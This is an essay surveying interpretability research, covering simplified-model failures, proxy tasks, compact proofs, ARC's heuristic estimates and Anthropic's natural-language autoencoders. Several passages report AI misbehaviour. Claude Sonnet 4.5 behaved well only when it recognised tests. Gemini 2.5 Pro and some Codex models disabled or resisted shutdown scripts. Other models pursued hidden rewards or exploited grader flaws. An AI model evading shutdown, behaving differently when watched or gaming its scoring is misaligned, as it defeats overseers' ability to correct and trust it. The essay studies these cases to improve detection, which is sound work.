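A case from outside AI shows how an idealisation can fail. To save computing time, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution counted deposits from roads only within 5 kilometres, but counted deposits from farms much further away. The modellers later removed this shortcut because it overstated farms' share of the pollution. The shortcut was arguably no cruder than ignoring the attraction between gas molecules, but people used the model to decide who was responsible for the pollution, and the shortcut changed the answer.

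### Simplified models on new inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) uses small transformers to test how far people can trust a simplification that works on familiar inputs. The researchers trained some of these networks on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting, to predict which bracket closes next. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket must be round because the round one is still open. They then tested the networks on familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets with different bracket types, on new arrangements, and on strings with deeper nesting.

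The networks were perfect on familiar arrangements, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on the deeper strings. One layer seemed to compute how deeply nested each bracket was, and the next seemed to search for the latest unmatched bracket at the same depth. The network matched brackets by comparing lists of 32 numbers. The researchers simplified these lists by keeping only the directions in which the numbers varied most across a sample of training strings, a common step in interpretability research.

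With only four directions left, the simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements it often differed, although the original still got nearly everything right. Anyone using the simplified version to predict the original's behavior would have expected the original to fail in cases where it succeeded. The simplified version kept whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but blurred the exact depth, so it could confuse a bracket at depth 3 with one at depth 5. That mistake seems to matter less in the familiar strings, which were short.

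A different simplification misled in the other direction. The original network spreads its attention over several brackets, and the researchers made it attend only to the highest-scoring one. The simplified version matched the original except on deeper strings, where it did slightly better, so someone relying on it would have overestimated how well the original handled them.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head (a component that fetches information from earlier in the text) at a time. They then measured how often the simplified and original networks agreed, counting only characters that the original had predicted correctly. Agreement was generally lower in the new languages. The worst case was a head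 that helps to copy words used earlier in the program. With that head simplified, the networks agreed on 75% of characters in repeated words in Java, and on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

The gap was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, and there was no visible gap for Java code with deeper nesting. It was largest when the network had to use one particular piece of information exactly, as in copying a name. The team studied small networks and simplified one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would make the differences larger, but they did not test this. The experiments show that close agreement on familiar inputs is weak evidence of agreement on new ones, but they don't show that simplified accounts usually fail on new inputs.

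### Explanations at a stated precision

A defender of approximate accounts can reply that every explanation has limits and that the mistake lies in not stating them. A careful explanation would name the inputs it covers, the quantity it predicts and the error it allows. If *f* is the network and *g* the simplified account, the claim is

|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ *ε* for every *x* in *D*,

where *D* is the range of inputs and *ε* the largest error allowed. The gas law meets a small *ε* if *D* covers carbon dioxide at ordinary pressure, but not if *D* includes 50 times that pressure. On this reply, the bracket experiment didn't refute the simplified account but found the edge of its range.

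The reply is correct, but it helps less with AI systems than with gases. Physicists have measured gases at high pressure and have a theory that explains why the simple law fails there. People who want to rely on a network are often most interested in inputs that nobody has tried. They could widen the tested range, but no amount of testing would show whether the inputs still outside it belong in *D*. They could also find out what the simplification discards. Friedman and colleagues could explain why the four-direction version failed because they had looked at how the network represents depth. Anyone who wants to use an approximate account beyond the tested range therefore needs to know at least the part of the mechanism that determines where the approximation fails.

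Explanations that each cover a limited range of inputs may also fail to combine into a single explanation. A mathematician who read *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether small sets, each with its own mechanistic explanation, could cover all the relevant inputs and still leave the whole unexplained. Similarly, an atlas can cover the Earth with pages that are each nearly accurate, although no single flat map is accurate everywhere. A collection of such explanations could be very useful if people knew which one applied to a given input, but they would need to know something about how the network sorts its inputs.

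### Trusting results without a mechanism

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that hospitals should judge diagnostic AI by rigorous evidence of its accuracy in the setting where they will use it, even if nobody can explain how it works. He notes that doctors already use treatments this way. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies people's moods. In both cases, they relied on evidence that patients got better.

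A convincing mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but it took a large trial to show that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

London's argument is strongest when the test resembles the model's eventual use. The pneumonia networks would have passed any test on hospital records. A trial in which doctors followed the networks' advice might have exposed the fault, but only by harming patients, whereas the readable rule exposed it before anyone was harmed. Trial results can also go out of date. If a hospital changes how it treats asthmatics, the relation between asthma and survival changes too, and earlier results no longer show whether the network is safe.

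Emily Sullivan makes a related argument about science in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). She argues that when scientists try to learn about the world from a network they can't see into, the main obstacle is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, which she calls link uncertainty. Ignorance of the model's inner workings matters less, in her view. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to what they understand. A network said to identify people's sexual orientation from their faces has no such evidence behind it, and reading its weights would not supply any.

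In the pneumonia case, the problem was the link, because the pattern in the records was misleading. But somebody had to notice that asthma lowered the predicted risk before anyone could ask why. Sullivan's argument is also about using a network to understand diseases or moles. It doesn't help an engineer predict what the network will do with an unusual photograph. Fleisher adds that someone who knew what every part of a network responds to might still be puzzled, because the features could be too complicated for people to recognise.

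### The argument that full understanding is out of reach

The arguments so far would apply even to a network that people could fully understand. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that people cannot fully understand large AI models. They class these models with the weather and the brain as complex systems, in which a huge number of parts affect one another weakly. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should likewise start from large-scale patterns in a model.

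Their main argument is about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte, or under a billionth of the size. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they say, someone could probably build a far smaller model that did the same.

This is persuasive about an explanation that reproduces everything the model does, but people can understand how something works even if they cannot reproduce its contents. The sentence "the entries are in alphabetical order by surname" explains how to use a telephone directory with a million entries without listing any of the numbers. A language model's weights also store a great many facts, and an account of how the model retrieves them need not list them. But that account would not help someone who wanted to know in advance whether a particular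 fact was wrong.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that any short account leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They mention a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different set of sentences. They also describe how researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

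These criticisms are fair, but they apply just as much to representation engineering, the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. Researchers using it look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. A single pattern for honesty is also a short account, and it may also miss rare cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott's best defence of the approach is its practical results. They report that researchers have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack, and people can check such results without a complete explanation.

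A more abstract argument comes from what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Some processes follow simple rules, yet nobody can find out what they will do except by running them. One of his examples is a row of white cells with a single black cell in the middle. Each further row depends on the row above. A cell turns black if exactly one of these statements is true:

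- the cell above and to its left is black;
- at least one of the cells directly above and above to its right is black.

With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The middle cell is black, black, white and then black, and nobody has found a pattern in the colours that follow. To learn its colour after a million steps, people have to calculate nearly everything before it, although there is no proof that a shortcut is impossible.

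If a trained network's computation were irreducible, no summary would predict its output for every input. People could still run the network easily, but they would learn only what it does on the inputs they tried. The argument has two gaps. First, size and complexity don't make a process irreducible, and nobody has shown that the computations people care about in trained networks are irreducible. Theorems about the worst possible networks don't show this either, because training may not produce those networks. Second, even an irreducible process allows some predictions, so irreducibility is an argument against complete accounts but leaves room for partial ones. In Wolfram's example, the pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step, and its outermost cells are always black. People can therefore predict, without running the process, that after a million steps the pattern will be 2,000,001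 cells wide with a black cell at each end.

Some researchers find this too pessimistic. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to the claim that faithful explanations become useless as systems grow. It argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. But people built only the training procedure, and biologists seldom try to explain a whole organism at the level of its molecules. The comparison with biology is therefore a better reason to keep trying than to expect a complete explanation.

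The reader who told Gao that no person can hold all the detail in an AI system also suggested that Gao's supporters might settle for answers that are not certain but much more reliable than those from other methods. The reader asked why anyone would still call that ambitious rather than pragmatic. If both sides accept incomplete answers, they disagree mainly about how much detail is worth the effort.

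### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely, but announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had changed direction. The team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether this amounts to giving up, then concedes that, strictly speaking, it has given up on complete reverse-engineering. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summed up his position by calling the most ambitious vision "probably dead". The team doesn't want everyone else to stop, and describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

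One reason was disappointing progress. Sparse autoencoders leave part of a network's activations unexplained, and the team sees no sign that this error will disappear. Larger autoencoders find concepts in what smaller ones left unexplained, which suggests that it isn't just noise. Self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret. Current models also write out long chains of reasoning, choose between words at random and use outside tools, so explaining what a model did may require following thousands of separate calculations.

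The team thinks a network has some readable structure, which accounts for the main influences on its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It thinks nearly all successes so far have come from the readable part, and it is willing to ignore the tail or put limits on how much harm the tail can do. The bracket experiment is a warning about this plan, because the four strongest directions were enough to reproduce the network's predictions on familiar arrangements, but the network relied on finer detail outside them to handle new ones.

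Google DeepMind's team measures progress by proxy tasks instead of full understanding. A proxy task stands in for a goal researchers can't test yet, and it gives a clear result on today's models. The team cites its own 2024 work to show why such tasks are needed. It had judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt a network's activations from a few features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a given improvement was good for. It now asks whether success on a task would convince people that they were closer to the goal.

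The leading example comes from Anthropic. In its usual tests for misbehaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate had fallen to 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and treated the difference as a pattern for "this is a test". When they subtracted that pattern while the model worked, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model, but it was enough to show that the 0% was misleading.

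The 8% figure is uncertain because, as Google DeepMind notes, the pattern might have contained something connected with misbehaviour. Subtracting it would then have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it. The team doesn't believe this happened, but ruling it out would require knowing more about what the pattern does inside the model, which is the kind of knowledge the programme is meant to do without.

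In another case, the team explained a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took precedence. When they added a sentence saying that shutdown had priority over everything else, the model complied every time. This is an explanation by goals, as Dennett recommended, and the team tested it by changing the instructions. Its range is limited, since another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the added sentence.

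### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

The heart drugs failed because doctors had measured progress by irregular heartbeats when they cared about deaths. Proxy tasks carry the same risk. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now." It would get a perfect score on a badly chosen test but miss any model that lied without announcing it. The team advises researchers to keep checking whether a task still measures progress toward the goal and to replace it when it doesn't.

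Another criticism is that people often make useful discoveries before anyone knows what they are good for. A reader of the team's announcement asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict, before developing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and then keeping only the plans likely to prove useful within ten years. The team accepts that this might be right and says its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. It thinks researchers currently do too much of it because they enjoy it. It also admits that it can't easily tell how many people are really working on full reverse-engineering.

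In 2026 a critic argued that the programme tries to judge work by two standards, understanding a model and changing its behaviour, and that the second will displace the first. Work on a model's internals is slow and expensive, so if people compare it with faster, cheaper methods such as rewriting the prompt, it will often lose, even when it has taught them something. The critic expects the surviving projects to be those that improved a measured result. The critic's example is a recent technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers warn that the describing model may report reasoning that the activations don't contain, so a description could be useful without being an explanation.

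Google DeepMind has a partial answer, because a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. A researcher can also predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving people, and then test the prediction. For projects that aim at understanding, the team mainly wants correct predictions of this kind and cares less whether another method would have taken less effort.

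The critic's worry still applies to research whose results come late. The team wants full reverse-engineering to be judged, like everything else, by what it achieves on tasks. It recommends checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress, though it allows longer for some kinds of research. A project that needs ten years to explain one small network completely would have little to show at most of those checks, even if it was going to succeed.

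## The view that a mechanism can be captured without anyone understanding it

A list of a network's weights is a completely faithful description of it, and a computer can use the list to find the output for any input. But the list is much less useful for questions about many inputs at once. To learn how often the network fails over billions of inputs, someone would have to run it on a great many of them. People who hold the third view want explanations that let a computer answer such questions with less computation or more reliably, and they accept that no person may be able to read them.

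Their case starts from what people want an explanation for. Gao hopes that understanding networks will help researchers find hidden faults and predict when a safety method will stop working. Neither task requires a person to understand the mechanism, as long as a computer can use an accurate description of it and report the answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about size is also much weaker here, because a computer can work with an explanation that takes up terabytes. The explanation doesn't have to use human concepts either. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers may be able to locate a representation and measure its effects without being able to say what it means. A computer could still include that representation in a calculation.

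### Proofs built on a mechanism

The strictest version of this idea is to use knowledge of a network's mechanism in a mathematical proof about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or almost 17 million, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by trying them all. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and adding a fifth number would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64.

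The researchers then worked out how the networks find the largest number. A network divides its attention among the four numbers, and each possible number attracts about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The network then copies whichever number gets the most attention, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

This knowledge allows a shorter proof. For example, the researchers showed that the network must get the input 12, 50, 31, 7 right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, such as 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7. The simpler inputs keep the largest number and the last one, and contain at most one other value. There are far fewer of them, so the proof needs about 34 million operations, while trying every input would take some four million times as many. The proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average, a little below the true figure.

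The team built 102 proof strategies. Those that relied on more of the mechanism needed only two to four million operations, but the best of them guaranteed about 70%, and some guaranteed almost nothing. Among proofs of the same kind, networks that matched the simplified mechanism more closely tended to get better guarantees.

Each proof has two parts. One is a program *C* that examines a network's weights and returns a number. The other is an ordinary mathematical argument, which people wrote, that

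*C*(*M*) ≤ accuracy of *M*

for every network *M* of this design. A researcher who has misunderstood a particular network therefore can't prove something false about it. The mistake only makes the guarantee weaker. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this reason as a test of mechanistic explanations from any source. A researcher turns the explanation into a program of this kind, then sees how close the guarantee comes to the true accuracy and how much computing it takes. This avoids one problem with intervention tests, in which a wrong explanation can pass because the researcher had so much freedom in matching it to the activations.

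The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors. How much attention each number receives depends on a large table of values. One pattern in this table, the preference for larger numbers, is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest, so the researchers could keep that pattern and put a limit on everything else. But the table is the product of four smaller ones. When the researchers simplified each of these separately and allowed for the worst way the errors could combine, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

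For example, suppose 10,000 errors each add or subtract 1. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 100. A proof that can't rule out all the signs being the same has to allow for a total of 10,000. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why the errors cancel, in which case understanding the network better would not shorten the proof.

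### Explanations that assume no hidden pattern

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, funded the study of compact proofs and concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that mathematicians have the same difficulty when they try to prove that a pattern is absent. For example, hardly anyone doubts that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but nobody has proved it.

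People believe the digits are equally common because they see no reason why one should be more common than another. ARC wants to make this kind of reasoning precise. A heuristic explanation starts by assuming there is no structure, then gives the best guess given whatever structure someone has pointed out. Unlike a proof, it can be revised if someone points out more.

Suppose someone wants the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before they calculate any roots, their best guess for each digit is 4.5, which makes the total 90. If they then learn that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Learning that the sixth digit of √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. Once they know all twenty digits, the estimate is exact.

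For a neural network, the quantity might be its accuracy, and the structure might be a fact about its weights. ARC wants a program to do the updating, much as a proof checker determines whether a formal proof is valid. The explanation is then an input to the program, and it could be as large and unreadable as the network itself.

ARC tried this on the networks that find the largest of four numbers. Its explanation used roughly the same analysis as the 34-million-operation proof, but with estimates of the errors instead of worst-case bounds. The resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved guarantees were, but the true accuracy could be lower than estimated.

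### Counting what remains surprising

A program that accepts any explanation needs a way to tell good ones from bad. ARC's method is surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a network's behaviour still is once someone has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise in the behaviour given the explanation.

Surprise is measured in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling one toss of a fair coin, and an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. The first term counts the facts in the explanation that could easily have been different, and the second counts what the explanation leaves to chance.

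ARC gives the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It takes eight true-or-false inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, and outputs TRUE for all of them. With no explanation, each output looks like a coin toss that happened to come up TRUE. The total surprise is 0 bits for the explanation plus 256 bits for the outputs, or 256 bits.

Someone then notices that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs. This costs one bit, since the gate could have been an AND. Each TRUE output now has a probability of 0.75, and the total falls to

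1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107 bits.

The circuit has two halves that feed into this final gate. The NOT gates in the lower half follow a regular pattern relative to those in the upper half. Noticing this costs another 15 bits and raises the probability of TRUE only to about 0.78, so the total hardly changes. But wherever the upper half has an AND, the lower half has an OR, and the reverse. This costs seven more bits. Together, the patterns mean that the lower half always gives the opposite answer to the upper half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. Nothing is left to chance, and the total is

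1 + 15 + 7 + 0 = 23 bits.

This gives a better reply to the complaint, in *Causal scrubbing*, that a lookup table is accurate but explains nothing. A table of this circuit's outputs would take 256 bits, so the 23-bit explanation is much better. If a network has only memorised unrelated facts, however, there may be no explanation with a lower total than a table, and ARC would then accept the table. The method also suggests stopping the search once the total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, because there is then no reason to expect a better explanation.

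A computer can count the bits in an explanation without anyone understanding it, which suits ARC's purpose. But the circuit is an unusually favourable case, because its designer copied one half from the other and knew there was nothing more to find.

### Estimates without samples

ARC now mostly works with numerical estimates. A mechanistic estimate of some quantity, such as a network's accuracy, is calculated from the network's structure instead of generalised from examples. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results.

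A single neuron shows the difference between calculating an average output from the weights and estimating it by sampling. Suppose the neuron multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. The inputs are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum then follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron's average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating that average by sampling would take about 21,000 random inputs to get a typical error of 1%.

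ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) makes this comparison the organisation's main goal. The paper conjectures that, given suitable information about the network, some mechanistic method can always match sampling for the same amount of computing. This is a clearer target than "understand the network", and anyone can check whether a method meets it.

ARC's main result so far came in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends the single-neuron calculation to whole networks with random weights. Activations stop following a bell curve after the first layer, so the method carries a description of their distribution from each layer to the next. This description includes the activations' averages, how pairs of them vary together, and further quantities called cumulants, which measure departures from a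 bell curve. Tracking more cumulants gives a better estimate but takes longer.

For a network with *n* neurons per layer and a mean squared error of ε², they proved that computing time grows as

*n*²/ε² for sampling, and *n*/ε² for their best method.

The proof applies to a fixed number of layers, small enough errors and a convenient class of functions inside the neurons. The team also tested networks with a more common function, which replaces negative values with zero. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient for four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

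A network with random weights has learned nothing, so this result is far from explaining a useful network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares it to part of the first step in a proof by induction, with trained networks still to be handled. Training adjusts the weights to fit one another, so treating them as random no longer gives a good estimate. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing the weights into a structured part selected by training and a random remainder, but leave this to future work. ARC says in *AlgZoo* that even matching sampling on one trained network with 432 weights would be a major breakthrough.

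### Rare failures and unfamiliar reasons

ARC's first intended use is estimating the chance of rare failures. A model that fails on one input in ten million will probably pass a million tests, but it would fail about ten times a day if it received 100 million requests a day. The failure may also become more common when conditions change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

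Wu and colleagues tested this use on their random networks by estimating how often an output would exceed a high threshold. They gave their method about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take. For an event with a probability of one in 570,000, that many samples would have about a 1% chance of including even one case, while the mechanistic estimate was typically off by less than 30%. It also outperformed the other methods they tried for events up to nearly 100 times rarer.

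If this worked for trained models, developers could estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it to lower that estimate. ARC proposes to continue training until the estimate is acceptably small. Ordinary training corrects only the failures that occur during it, so it may miss very rare ones.

The second use is to detect when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason, which researchers call mechanistic anomaly detection. A computer would first find an explanation of why the model's outputs look good on inputs that people trust, then check whether the same explanation accounts for the output on each new input. *Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) describes a robot arm that was supposed to grasp a yellow ball but learned to place its hand in front of the camera so that it only looked as if it was holding the ball. Someone who saw only the video would approve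 of either behaviour. If the arm usually grasped the ball and then used this trick once, the detector could raise an alarm, because the image would look right for a different reason.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes the programme as two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation of this kind. Mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising pattern they have found, and Christiano thinks neural networks differ only in being more complicated. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour by training. He gives this second bet less than even odds, and puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

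Hilton notes that the first bet requires only a heuristic argument for each pattern, not a proof. But the successes Christiano cites are explanations that people understood, so they are weaker evidence that there are useful explanations nobody could follow. So far, almost no evidence from trained networks supports the second bet.

### Explanations written by another model

One AI model can also explain another. This proposal differs in that a person reads the explanation, although nobody can follow how the explaining model arrived at it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind that Anthropic developed.

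The method uses two copies of the model that researchers want to explain. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it, a few paragraphs long. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. If *h* is the original, *ĥ* the rebuilt version and *h̄* the average activation, the score is

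1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖².

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The Anthropic models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have helped trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. They showed that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it answered. The team suspected faulty training examples and later found ones in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

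The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. In one experiment, they asked the model for an odd number, but the instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of an activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation made the model give odd numbers much more often. Random changes of the same kind had less effect. The result is fragile because the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

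In a larger test, AI agents had to find out why a model with a planted hidden aim behaved strangely. The model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents that could read the descriptions sometimes identified this cause without access to the training data, while agents with sparse autoencoders did not do so reliably.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. A description of an activation from a text about Korean history might name a historical source that the text never mentions. The error rate stayed roughly constant during training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. These findings cover only claims about the text, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check by reading it. They had no comparable check on claims about what the model was thinking.

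Rebuilding the activation from its description doesn't solve this problem. If a false claim in the description carried no information about the activation, deleting it should do little harm to the reconstruction. Deleting true claims did more harm on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

A more basic weakness appeared in some early training runs, where the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction score went up. The two copies could pass information in a form that people couldn't read, much as ARC's explanations might be accurate but unreadable. To keep the text readable, the team first trained the copies on summaries in which another model guessed what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. The team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases. In later tests,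 rewording the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, which suggests that the copies weren't relying heavily on hidden codes.

Even an accurate description covers only the information present at one point in the computation. It leaves out the steps that produced that information, so it is not an account of the mechanism. The describing model may also add inferences that the original model never made. Some information may be impossible to put into words, such as the trigger for behaviour that someone has secretly planted in a model.

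Been Kim and colleagues proposed a more conversational approach in 2025, in which language models teach their users by keeping track of what each person already understands and adapting the explanation to it. They accept that this may sacrifice completeness, and that it is less suitable for high-stakes cases in which a model may be deceptive.

### Trusting the checker

If nobody understands an explanation, people still have to decide whether to trust the program that checks it or the model that wrote it. Mathematicians faced this question in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, far too many for anyone to verify by hand, and some mathematicians hesitated to call it a proof.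 In 2005, Georges Gonthier finished a version that a general-purpose proof checker could verify in full.

Mathematicians now accept the theorem although nobody has followed every case. Their trust depends on a small part that people do understand. They can understand what the theorem states and how the cases combine to prove it, and they can study the checker, which is much simpler than the proof and has been tested on many other proofs.

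Compact proofs have the same advantage. People can read the argument that the program *C* never overstates a network's accuracy, even if nobody reads the millions of operations that follow. So the objection is weak against proofs, but proofs also seem the method least likely to work for large networks.

Heuristic estimates are harder to trust. Wu and colleagues could check their averages by running about 17 billion samples through each small network. ARC's estimates would be most valuable for failures too rare to find by sampling, where nobody could check them this way. An estimate can also be badly wrong if it misses some structure. For example, a method that treats everything unexplained as random may never detect a trigger that someone has hidden in a network. ARC therefore expects to build its explanations during training, which an outsider with only the finished model couldn't do.

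The problem is most severe when an AI model does the explaining, because the explainer is another large network that nobody understands. In the test with the hidden aim, Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 by reading descriptions from a copy of the same model, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the aim, and they had marked 22 reports themselves to adjust the grader. In a real investigation, nobody would know the answer. The case of the unexpected Russian is convincing mainly because the researchers then found the faulty training examples, which anyone could read.

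Anthropic's team argues that the describing model may be honest even when the original model is not, because training rewards it for conveying what the activation contains. This is a reason for some confidence, but the describing model's many false statements show that the reward doesn't ensure accuracy.

### Choosing what to check

A computer can answer a question without anyone understanding the mechanism, but someone must first choose the question. A valid proof that the pneumonia network was accurate on hospital records would not have revealed the danger of the asthma rule, because nobody yet knew to ask about asthmatics who did not get intensive care.

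Mechanistic anomaly detection partly answers this, since nobody has to specify in advance what might go wrong. But it detects departures from the usual reasons for a model's behaviour, so it would miss a fault in those reasons. The network presumably rated asthmatics as low-risk in the same way every time. The real robot arm has the same problem, because it learned its trick during training. An alarm also doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, as the model may just have received an unusual input. In an interview with Mark Xu of ARC, Filan (2023) treats the link between such anomalies and bad behaviour as one of the core problems.

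ARC's estimates also require a precise definition of the failure and of the inputs to consider. Both are easy to define for a random network whose inputs follow a bell curve. Nobody has a formula for the requests that people will send to a language model, or for which of its answers would contribute to a catastrophe. A developer could train a second model to recognise catastrophic answers, but people would then have to trust that model's classifications.

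Descriptions in ordinary language are more useful at this stage because they can suggest questions that nobody had thought to ask. Researchers investigating the switch to Russian would not have known to ask whether the model had made an inference about the user's first language. They got the idea from the descriptions, and they could see why it mattered because they understood what it meant.

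## Whether a network has a single true mechanism

Anyone who wants an explanation to match the true mechanism assumes that some kind of evidence could single that mechanism out. An explanation is "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets a given standard of evidence. Two numbers aren't identifiable from their sum, for example. Someone who knows only that they add up to 10 can't tell whether they are 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, however often they check the total.

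Researchers can read a network's weights, so the doubt concerns only its mechanism.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the usual standards. They used networks so small that a computer could list the candidate explanations. One network computed exclusive-or (XOR), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if exactly one of them is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output.

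Many researchers first look for a circuit and then try to interpret it, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what". To imitate this strategy, they checked every possible circuit in the network and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading was valid if some cut-off separated the activations that should mean 1 from those that should mean 0. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

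In the opposite strategy, "what-then-where", researchers start from an algorithm and search for it in the network. For XOR, an algorithm might compute "A or B" and "A and B", then output 1 if "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false. The team used interchange interventions to test ways of assigning the intermediate steps of two algorithms to groups of neurons. They found 159 assignments with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from the two searches conflict, because they answer the same question at the same level of detail but give different steps, or put the same step in different neurons.

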